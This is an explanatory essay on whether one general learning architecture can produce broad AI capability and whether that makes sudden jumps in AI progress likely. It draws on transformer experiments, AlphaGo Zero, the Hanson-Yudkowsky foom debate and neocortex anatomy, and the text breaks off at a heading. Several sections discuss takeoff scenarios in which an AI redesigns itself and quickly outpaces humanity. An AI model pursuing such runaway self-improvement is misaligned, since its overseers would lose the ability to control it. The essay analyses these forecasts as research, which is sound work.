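# Can one general learning architecture produce broad capability, and would that make sudden jumps in AI more likely?

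## What is being asked, and how the answer bears on sudden jumps

A learning architecture is the fixed design of a system that learns, which specifies its units, how they connect, and how signals pass between them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neuroscience think that one such design, repeated throughout a system and given enough size and data, can produce abilities as different as vision, language and scientific reasoning. Others think that such a wide range of abilities needs many specialised mechanisms, or a learning method that nobody has found yet.

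The disagreement affects how people forecast AI. Broad capability means competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks the designers never had in mind. If a single design is enough to produce it, AI could perhaps go from modest to very broad ability in one step, leaving governments and companies little time to respond. But inferring a sudden jump from a single design takes further assumptions about what researchers have already discovered and how much computing power they have.

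### One design, two skills

Chess and speech are useful examples because researchers have trained the same kind of neural network, the transformer, on each. The transformer design dates from 2017 and is also the basis of large language models. Like other neural networks, a transformer consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights.

For speech, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained a transformer on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. They chose an existing design so that nobody could credit the results to a better network. For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million online games. Given a board position, written as a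 string of 77 symbols, and a candidate move, it estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program plays the move with the highest estimate, without explicitly searching through possible continuations. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people.

The chess network and the speech network have nearly the same architecture, except that the speech network has one stack of transformer layers for the audio and another that produces text, while the chess network has a single stack. They also have nearly the same learning algorithm, the rule by which a system changes its connections. The network makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The networks differ in content, meaning whatever a system knows or can do because of what it has learned or what people have given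 it. One can judge chess positions and the other can transcribe speech, but neither can do both.

Scale is also separate. It covers the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used in training. Radford and colleagues built their speech network in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights without changing the basic design.

Discussions of architecture often leave out the objective, which is the measure of success used in training. In the chess case the objective was agreement with a chess engine's evaluations, and in the speech case it was agreement with a transcript. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists the objective, architecture and learning rule as the central components that designers specify, and *Beyond the reducing valve* adds training data as a fourth. Because people have to choose all of these, it is harder than it looks to credit an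 ability to the architecture alone.

### What "alone" could mean

One meaning of "general" is "without task-specific parts". The chess network comes close, since it takes in a plain string of symbols. The speech network is a little less general, because software first converts the sound into a chart of its frequencies, and two small layers built for audio process that chart before it reaches the transformer layers. These additions are minor, but task-specific parts can still help. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave a transformer a way of representing relations between squares that suits chess, and it matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. A general design may therefore be sufficient for a task but use much more computation than a specialized one.

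"Alone" can also mean "without innate goals or rewards", but even strong believers in general learning accept that some of these are innate. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain learns nearly all of its significant mental algorithms, but he treats the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits as innate. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) go further in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposing that the brain has many objectives, which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. If they are right, a uniform architecture could owe much of its varied ability to varied goals.

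The most demanding meaning is "without human-supplied data and tools". The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues falls far short of this standard. Its positions came from human games, and its labels came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, which would have needed about 8,864 days on a single processor to produce them. Stockfish's evaluation network had itself learned from an earlier version of the engine that used human rules of thumb. BT4, the network that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines, is also a transformer, with 15 layers to the other's 16, and plays at grandmaster level without search. But it learned from games that the system played against itself. People supplied the rules, the aim of winning and the search procedure that guided those games, but no human games to imitate.

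BT4 passes on human examples but fails on goals, and two networks of almost the same design and strength differ completely in how much human chess they learned from. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests five newer speech recognisers that feed audio into a language model already trained on text. These systems seem more general because speech and text share learned content as well as a design, but they now depend on a large amount of human writing. Anyone who claims that an architecture "alone" did something should specify which kind of help was absent.

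### What counts as a jump

A jump is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Under its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group calculates how long it would have taken to get from the previous record to the new one at the average yearly rate of progress up to the previous record, then subtracts the years that actually passed between the two.

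Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground at once shows no jump. AI Impacts treats jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large.

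The result depends on the curve one draws through the earlier records. Imagine a measure that stood at 25, 50 and 100 in successive years and reaches 800 the year after. Someone who reads the early records as yearly doubling counts three doublings in one year, which is a jump of two years. Someone who reads them as a straight line, rising 37.5 a year, gets a jump of almost eighteen. Two people can agree on every data point and still disagree about whether anything sudden happened. (AI Impacts leans towards the exponential reading in doubtful cases, which makes its jumps smaller.)

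Progress can also be extremely fast without a jump. If each improvement in AI helps researchers reach the next one a little sooner, progress gradually speeds up. Eventually a month may bring as much progress as a year once did, without any single advance standing far above the preceding trend. People call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps arguments about AI risk, distinguishes it from a jump and classifies well-known forecasters by which of the two they expect. By its account, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects an explosion without a jump, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of danger from advanced AI, expects both. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but does expect an economy that doubles in weeks or months. The absence of a jump might not reassure someone who has to prepare for such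 a world.

### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the name "one algorithm" for the main way a general architecture could lead to a sudden jump. "Algorithm" here includes both the architecture and the learning rule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

The argument is that people tend to discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps in one. If the technology is also very valuable, each step should bring a large gain on some measure that people care about. Intelligence, or something close enough to it, may be both simple and valuable, in which case its discovery would produce a jump.

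AI Impacts lists a few reasons to think intelligence is simple. One is that evolution reached it fairly quickly, and another is that the mental moves Go requires might, with some additions, cover a large class of intellectual work. It also seems possible that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the simple approach to intelligence, in which case the conclusion about sudden jumps would change.

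If one simple algorithm is enough for AGI, the chance of a sudden jump depends on whether researchers have already found it. If they haven't, finding it could cause a jump. If they have and still lack AGI, what remains is mostly scale, along with some adjustment. Hardware normally accumulates gradually, so ability would probably rise gradually too.

Both branches have exceptions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows for a jump when only hardware is missing, provided that a system with almost enough computing power is far weaker than one with enough. When software is missing, the size of the jump depends largely on how many discoveries remain. If they are all of similar size, the last of two closes half the gap, while the last of fifty closes a fiftieth. The exception is what the paper calls "missing gears", where the last part makes all the others useful. A computer copy of a whole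 brain is the likely example, since a copy that is 99 per cent complete would presumably have nothing like 99 per cent of the brain's abilities.

AI Impacts does not find the "one algorithm" argument convincing, because society has invented many simple things and large jumps have been rare in technology generally. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones, the chance in any given case is still low. A defender can reply that nothing so simple and so powerful has been invented before, but would then need a reason to think intelligence is that exceptional. AI Impacts would want good evidence for this, and also evidence that very simple inventions tend to produce jumps that earlier searches missed.

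The objection compares AI with other inventions, so its strength depends on which inventions are chosen. It shifts the burden of proof to those who expect a jump, but it does not show that a jump will not happen. Katja Grace, who started the collection of arguments to which this one belongs, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she found none of them compelling yet. She added that many people who had thought about the matter disagreed and that she was probably missing something.

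### Three views and their forecasts

The scaling view is that present architectures will reach broad human-level capability mainly through more computation and data. It allows for incremental design changes and additions such as tool use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether this is enough as a central point of dispute among forecasters. On the scaling view, capability should rise with investment, and a jump would need a special cause, such as a sudden large increase in hardware or a threshold of scale beyond which capability rises sharply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which looks beyond human-level AI to superintelligence, leaves open whether enough quantity brings leaps in quality. It suggests that sustaining the growth in resources for long enough may be the more pressing problem.

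Some people accept the record of scaling but not the forecast. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) concedes that scale has widened the range of tasks AI can do, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence" because people still make design choices and adapt the systems to new tasks. The disagreement is partly over the word "alone", since a system could be extremely capable and still need that kind of help.

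The missing-algorithm view holds that one fairly simple algorithm suffices for general intelligence and that nobody has found it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends this view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He says the human cortex proves that this core exists, because it runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, though nobody yet understands how the cortex works. The idea of uniformity goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every region of the neocortex, the brain's layered outer sheet, performs the same basic operation. Of the three views, this one most directly predicts a jump, because Byrnes expects the discovery of the algorithm to bring superintelligence very quickly and with very little computation.

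On the many-parts view, there is no such core. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote: "The trick is that there is no trick." He saw intelligence as the joint product of many different processes, and pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with distinct structures and roles. If he was right, we should expect a long series of modest advances without a jump, although a missing-gears situation could arise here too if the parts were of little use until the last one was in place. In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen replies that differences between regions could still arise from common principles, much as comets and planets move differently under one law of gravity. His reply is fair, but it shows only that a simple explanation is possible. Nielsen himself favours a simple algorithm, but doubts that anyone will ever write one in a thousand lines of code.

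Two of these views allow for a uniform architecture but differ on jumps. They can differ because the way a system is built doesn't settle whether the field advances suddenly. The chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows that a uniform architecture can produce gradual gains. In a tournament among chess programs, networks of the same design with 9, 136 and 270 million weights earned ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. A fifteenfold increase in size added 234 points, and a further doubling added 40. One game and three sizes cannot establish how broad capability grows. The largest network also fell short of the engine it imitated, and Ruoss and colleagues thought that closing the gap might take a better architecture or better training methods rather than more scale.

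Uniformity would lead to a sudden jump only if the decisive algorithm is still undiscovered and few other discoveries are needed. The first working version would also have to beat the best existing systems by a wide margin, rather than start out weak and improve over several years as researchers learn to use it. Enough hardware would have to be available already, since otherwise the pace of chip-building would spread the gain over time.

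## Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content, and AlphaGo Zero as a test

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog how many discoveries researchers still needed to make to build broadly capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to describe an AI's abilities growing far beyond everyone else's within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky argued that a few insights into architecture could cause this within a single project. Hanson argued that capability comes mostly from content that many people slowly accumulate and share.

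### A few insights or thousands

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers use their own tools to build better tools. They keep the improvements secret and plan to emerge only when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

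Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how strongly each gain feeds into the next. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to redesign its own mind. He also held that "intelligence is about architecture", and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. In an in-person debate with Hanson in 2011, he guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from the human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them were major. He saw hardware as a minor obstacle, estimating in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

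In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the 2011 event, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. For a foom to happen, a team would have to find one such insight and build an AI around it. That AI would then have to find further insights faster than all the other teams together, and restructure itself to use them. Eventually it would have to think so well that, having started with almost no knowledge, it knew more than the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson did not count the ordinary advantages of silicon and rewritable code, since every competing team would have those.

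Hanson could imagine this happening but doubted that such insights were waiting to be found. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers commonly held that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones. Yudkowsky pointed to the common factor in human intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Hanson replied that something like brain chemistry could produce that correlation without any difference in design. They disagreed in the same way about the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to architecture and Hanson to culture.

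### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson based one of his arguments on Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired. Douglas Lenat built it around 1980 to search for useful rules of thumb, and it could revise the rules that guided its search. It won tournaments of a strategy game with tactics no human player had tried. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but it tended to stop making progress once it had exhausted the rules it started with.

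Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, with a program that draws inferences from them. He hoped that a system with enough of this content could ask questions, read and then learn for itself. Hanson found the theory plausible. He argued that if even Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, thought architecture was overrated, then a foom driven by architecture was less likely.

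This was weak evidence, since it rested on one researcher's interpretation of one disappointing program. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that Eurisko had lacked the kind of abstract understanding that lets people search efficiently. He also thought most of Cyc's knowledge was empty, and proposed testing this by replacing every English word inside an AI with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc would keep a little logic and arithmetic but lose everything it appeared to know about the world.

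By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it had too little content or the wrong kind. Cyc never became a route to general AI. Its failure is strong evidence against writing knowledge down by hand, but much weaker evidence against the importance of knowledge, because a system can also learn its content.

### Which premises concern uniformity and which concern speed

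The debate conflated claims about how a capable system is built with claims about how fast one project could pull ahead. In the debate, "architecture" usually included the learning algorithm.

| Premise | Held by | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| One general way of thinking can master almost any subject | Yudkowsky | Uniformity |
| Broad competence takes many partial tools and a mass of detail | Hanson | Uniformity |
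| A few large insights are still missing | Yudkowsky | Speed |
| Innovation comes mostly in small pieces | Hanson | Speed |
| An AI with the right architecture can quickly learn or rediscover what humanity knows | Yudkowsky | Speed |
| Rivals copy and trade with each other, so leads stay small | Hanson | Speed |
| An AI that improves its own design can sustain runaway growth | Yudkowsky | Speed |

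Like the three views described earlier, the uniformity premises don't settle how quickly AI would advance. A field could need only one more insight and still end up with a complicated machine, just as rocket engineers build complicated rockets using a few laws of physics.

Hanson's stress on content is also compatible with a uniform architecture, since one repeated design can hold a great deal of learned detail. He contradicts uniformity more directly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. His case for small leads does not depend on that claim. In 2008 he listed conditions that let the best competitor pull away from the rest, including "lumpy" designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks and shared standards work against a large lead, and he thought both had become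 more common since farming and industry spread.

Self-improvement is also a separate question from architecture. If people discover one powerful design, AI could advance suddenly without any system rewriting itself. An intelligence explosion could also come from many small improvements, without any great architectural insight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a later exchange on this point. Christiano, who expects such an explosion without a sudden jump, argued that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron triggers on average 0.999 others and explodes if it triggers 1.001. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Improvements to an AI don't decay as a neutron population does, so an AI that can keep improving itself even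 slowly is already past the threshold.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In October 2017 the company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that seemed to test architecture directly against content. People have built up knowledge of the board game Go over thousands of years, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it except the rules and became the strongest Go program yet.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a policy network, which started by imitating moves from expert human games, and a separate value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo Zero combines the two in a single neural network that takes in the current and recent board positions and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. It begins with random weights and learns from games against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human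 Knowledge*.

Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. At every position along a branch, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has rarely tried. On reaching a new position, the program runs the network once to evaluate it and updates the averages along the branch. After 1,600 such simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, it chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

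The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, so the training program uses the search's choices as a target. It adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the predicted result and z the actual one, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the search's, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The better network then guides a better search, which produces better targets. People wrote this loop, and the program never changes it. AlphaGo Zero improves its play but does not redesign itself, so it cannot test Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement.

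After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave most of the credit to the new learning algorithm. But architecture also mattered, as the researchers found in a separate experiment that trained four network designs on the same fixed set of games. Residual blocks, which let signals skip past layers, added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

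### What the ratings show

The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. DeepMind ran an internal tournament that included a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, and a player that used the same network without search.

| Program | Human games in training | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | No | 3,055 |
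| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | Yes | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 Elo points. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by about three, so taken literally, the version with search would be favored by more than 100,000 to one over the network alone. The superhuman player therefore combined a learned network with a search procedure that people designed and that needs the exact rules of Go to try out moves.

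Search contributed even to the 3,055 points the network scored alone, because it had supplied the moves the network learned from. The grandmaster-level chess networks discussed earlier also learned from programs that search.

In another comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the self-taught one to predict the moves in human games. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Since the architecture was the same, the difference came from the training data and targets.

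The ratings also complicate the idea that discarding human knowledge produced a breakthrough. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but kept human data and hand-designed inputs, and it was already rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero added another 327. From October 2015 to January 2017, DeepMind's programs had improved by about 1,370 points a year. At that rate, 327 points was roughly three months' progress, and it arrived nine months later, so by this measure AlphaGo Zero was not a jump over its predecessors.

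The original AlphaGo is a better candidate. In Silver and Hassabis's chart, Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, is rated around 1,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan. Some of that gap came from hardware, since AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's specialised chips to play.

### AlphaZero and its separate networks

Two months later, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, called the result AlphaZero. They removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that exploited the symmetry of the Go board and otherwise used nearly identical settings for all three games. The main change they made between games was to scale the randomness that makes the program explore to the number of legal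 moves.

Chess was a real test of AlphaZero's generality, because its network design suits Go better. The rules of Go are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, whereas a queen can cross a chessboard in one move and pawns only go forward. AlphaZero still overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. The training was short but used a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish without losing, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

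The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The architecture and the learning algorithm carried over between games, but none of the content did. A person who plays chess can use that experience when learning shogi, but AlphaZero had no way to do this. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of how a game unfolds, so it can search without a copy of the rules. This made the method more general, extending it to Atari video games, but researchers still trained it separately on each game.

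### What the two sides made of it

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. He said that on Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge should have protected the world against rapid gains, yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go theory and ended up with a stronger program. He added that DeepMind had not needed a market of companies supplying specialised components, and that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far beyond human players in about two years, without any self-improvement. He said he would have lost money betting against gains that fast.

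Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. These limits matter for the argument about content because a computer can produce unlimited practice games of Go and score each one perfectly, so the rules contain, in principle, everything a player needs to know. Biology and business don't work this way. He suspected that Hanson's side would rely on this difference, and asked them to state it as an assumption so that later evidence could test it.

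Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as programs that sort lists and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a good new tool of this kind. But most software solves problems through complicated combinations of simple tools, and he saw no reason to think this one was close to the last one needed. He cared about how one system compares with the rest of the world over a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He compared AlphaGo Zero's arrival to a large terrorist attack, which is weak evidence that attacks are getting worse, while every quiet day before it is weak evidence that they are not.

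That reply is convincing about breadth but less so about simplicity. Earlier Go programs were the kind of complicated combination Hanson had in mind, and DeepMind improved on them by removing parts. This one case from a board game is a little evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and it would be stronger evidence if simplification continued to improve broader systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that much of it applied equally well to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

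Christiano objected that too few people had been working on computer Go to produce the intermediate improvements, and he expected far fewer surprises like AlphaGo once investors put trillions of dollars into AI. He preferred the comparison with chess, where programs improved fairly smoothly. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it depends on what counts as the field. Many people were working on neural networks in 2015, but few of them were working on Go. A heavily funded industry could also neglect an approach that later turns out to matter.

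Even if AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, AI Impacts was unsure whether anyone had cared enough about that measure to try to improve it. It had not looked into the history. Performance on a neglected measure can jump as soon as someone competent works on it, which reveals little about measures that companies already compete on. AI Impacts added that one jump among many areas of AI research would not make jumps elsewhere much more likely, though a clear jump on a measure people had been trying to improve would change its view somewhat.

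### How the debate has aged

Nobody has settled whether Hanson or Yudkowsky won their debate. They wrote hundreds of pages but seldom made predictions precise enough to score, so later readers have often had to decide what each of them meant before asking whether he was right.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since learned systems overtook hand-coded knowledge in almost every area where the two competed. He was also right to expect AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first.

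Hanson's view of computation held up better than Yudkowsky's. In 2011 he wrote that most successes in AI come when falling hardware costs let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. That describes much of what followed, beginning with the image-recognition networks of 2012, which ran on graphics processors. Nothing in the following decade resembled human-level AI on a 1996 desktop. A defender of Yudkowsky can say that researchers were compensating for poor algorithms, and that today's methods would have gone a long way on the machines of 2008. That may be true, but researchers found those methods while using ever larger amounts of computation.

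Hanson also expected AI designs to converge as the field matured, making improvements easier to share. Yudkowsky, looking at the incompatible systems of 2008, expected each project's improvements to stay within that project. Designs did converge, and an improvement to one widely used network design now helps many applications. Sharing what a network has learned is harder. Developers can sometimes adapt or combine trained networks, but they often train new ones from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

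The evidence on content is mixed. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can do without human examples when it can generate its own practice and check the results. The broadest systems since then have learned from huge amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is valuable. But hardly any of that writing is in the form in which Lenat spent decades entering knowledge by hand.

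Yudkowsky's claim most relevant to uniform architectures comes from a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said that Hanson had expected systems to need separate training for many specific domains, while he himself had argued that a sophisticated architecture would generalise across domains. He added that GPT-3 then generalised more than he had argued for, with a simpler architecture. The published debate only partly supports this account. Yudkowsky did predict that human-level AI would work across many domains, but he did not clearly predict that a simple design would achieve breadth so early.

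If breadth can come early, one path to a sudden jump becomes less likely. A system that is useful across many subjects while still far below human ability gives people years of warning and gives companies something to improve step by step. Yudkowsky accepts that breadth can come early, but not that progress will therefore be gradual. In his exchange with Christiano, he called the generality of GPT-3 and MuZero "weirdly shallow" and said that neither was as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He saw no good reason to infer from such systems that AI must pass through a stage of nearly human depth in most subjects before it reaches the full depth of human thought.

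## How alike the areas of the neocortex are

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the human brain is a broadly capable system, so people use its anatomy as evidence about what such a system needs. Most of the argument concerns the neocortex, which contributes to perception, movement, language and planning. Anatomists divide it into areas, each with its own typical connections and function.

Mountcastle hypothesized in 1978 that areas of the neocortex share a basic operation, and that one area handles vision and another movement because they connect to different parts of the brain and body. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, that there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. If he was right, learning how a small piece of cortex operates would teach us something about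 all of it.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who writes about brain theory, later credited Mountcastle with the idea that all areas run a "common algorithm". Mountcastle had said only that their processing is similar in kind. Two areas could process information in similar ways and still need separate programs to imitate them, so his hypothesis is weaker than the version AI researchers usually cite.

### Layers, columns and a standard circuit

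A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. It connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Excitatory neurons make the neurons they signal more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. Most excitatory neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which have roughly triangular bodies.

Under a microscope, a stained slice of cortex shows bands of cells running parallel to the surface. Nineteenth-century anatomists counted between four and eight of these layers before six became the convention, as Plebe recounts in *The search of "canonical" explanations for the cerebral cortex* (2018). Layer 4 receives signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays information from the senses. This layer is prominent in sensory areas and faint in motor areas.

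Mountcastle had found another kind of order in the 1950s, when he recorded from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. When he lowered the electrode straight down, the neurons at every depth usually responded to the same kind of stimulus at the same spot on the body. When he lowered it at 45 degrees, the spot gradually shifted. He concluded that columns of cells up to half a millimetre wide run through all the layers. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) reports that the idea met so much scepticism that Mountcastle's co-workers asked not to be named as authors.

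The canonical microcircuit is a proposed wiring diagram for such a repeating unit. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (Barsotti, Correia and Cardona, 2021) traces it to work on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. In this circuit, excitatory neurons pass signals from the thalamus back and forth between layers, which amplifies weak inputs. Inhibitory neurons are active at the same time and limit the amplification. If every area contains this circuit, an area's function depends mostly on its inputs and where it sends its output.

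The column has not held up well as a universal building block. In primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, the columns for the angle of a line are about 0.1 millimetres wide and those for the left or right eye are about 0.5, so they can hardly be the same unit. Some anatomists look for much thinner minicolumns. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (Wallace, Zobay and colleagues, 2022) identifies them by long bundles of nerve fibres. The team found these bundles in the primary visual cortex of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs, but only shorter ones in mice, rats, ferrets, pigs and a hedgehog. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) discusses proposals to retire the column concept or replace it with the canonical microcircuit.

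### Counting neurons

The best-known numerical evidence for uniformity comes from Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*. They counted every neuron in a strip of cortex 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and 25 thick, running from the surface down to the white matter. They did this for six areas in mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and humans, using two or three brains of each species.

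| Area | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 109 | 110 | 102 |
| Touch | 112 | 109 | 104 |
| Frontal | 111 | 112 | 103 |
| Temporal | 111 | 110 | 108 |
| Parietal | 105 | 115 | 104 |
| Primary visual | 112 | 268 | 259 |

The cortex differs in thickness from area to area, but the neuron counts stayed near 110, except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Carlo and Stevens (2013) repeated the work with modern sampling methods in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* and confirmed the result.

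Other researchers disagree. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, found that the number of neurons under a given area of surface changes steadily from the front of the cortex to the back in seven primate species. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports that a team also found an uneven distribution of neurons after cutting the whole cortex of four primate species into small pieces. In mice, a region's surface area accounts for only about 54 per cent of the variation in its number of neurons, based on the figures in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*.

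Part of the conflict probably comes from sampling. Rockel and colleagues counted neurons at chosen sites in a few areas, whereas the later studies covered much more of the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* raises this objection and also reports that an elephant has on average 10,752 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, compared with 80,064 in a human.

Neuron counts are weak evidence about which algorithm a brain area runs. The speech-recognition network described earlier had the same basic design at very different sizes. Similarly, two brain areas could run the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons, or different algorithms with the same number.

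The neurons and their local connections also vary. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) collected many such differences in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, as part of a case against uniformity. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines as those in primary visual cortex. These small knobs receive most excitatory signals, so a prefrontal neuron can combine far more inputs. About 75 per cent of the inhibitory neurons in primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, while in prefrontal cortex the largest class, at about 45 per cent, contains calretinin. In motor cortex the main local pathway runs down from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas sensory areas have prominent pathways running up from layer 4.

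On other measures the cortex is very uniform. Plebe cites a review that put the density of synapses in the human cortex at about 500 billion per cubic centimetre, with a standard deviation of around 6 per cent. He adds that there is no agreed measure of uniformity. The cortex looks very regular compared with the brainstem, where neighbouring clusters of neurons can differ completely, but much less regular compared with a computer chip.

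### Recent molecular and wiring studies

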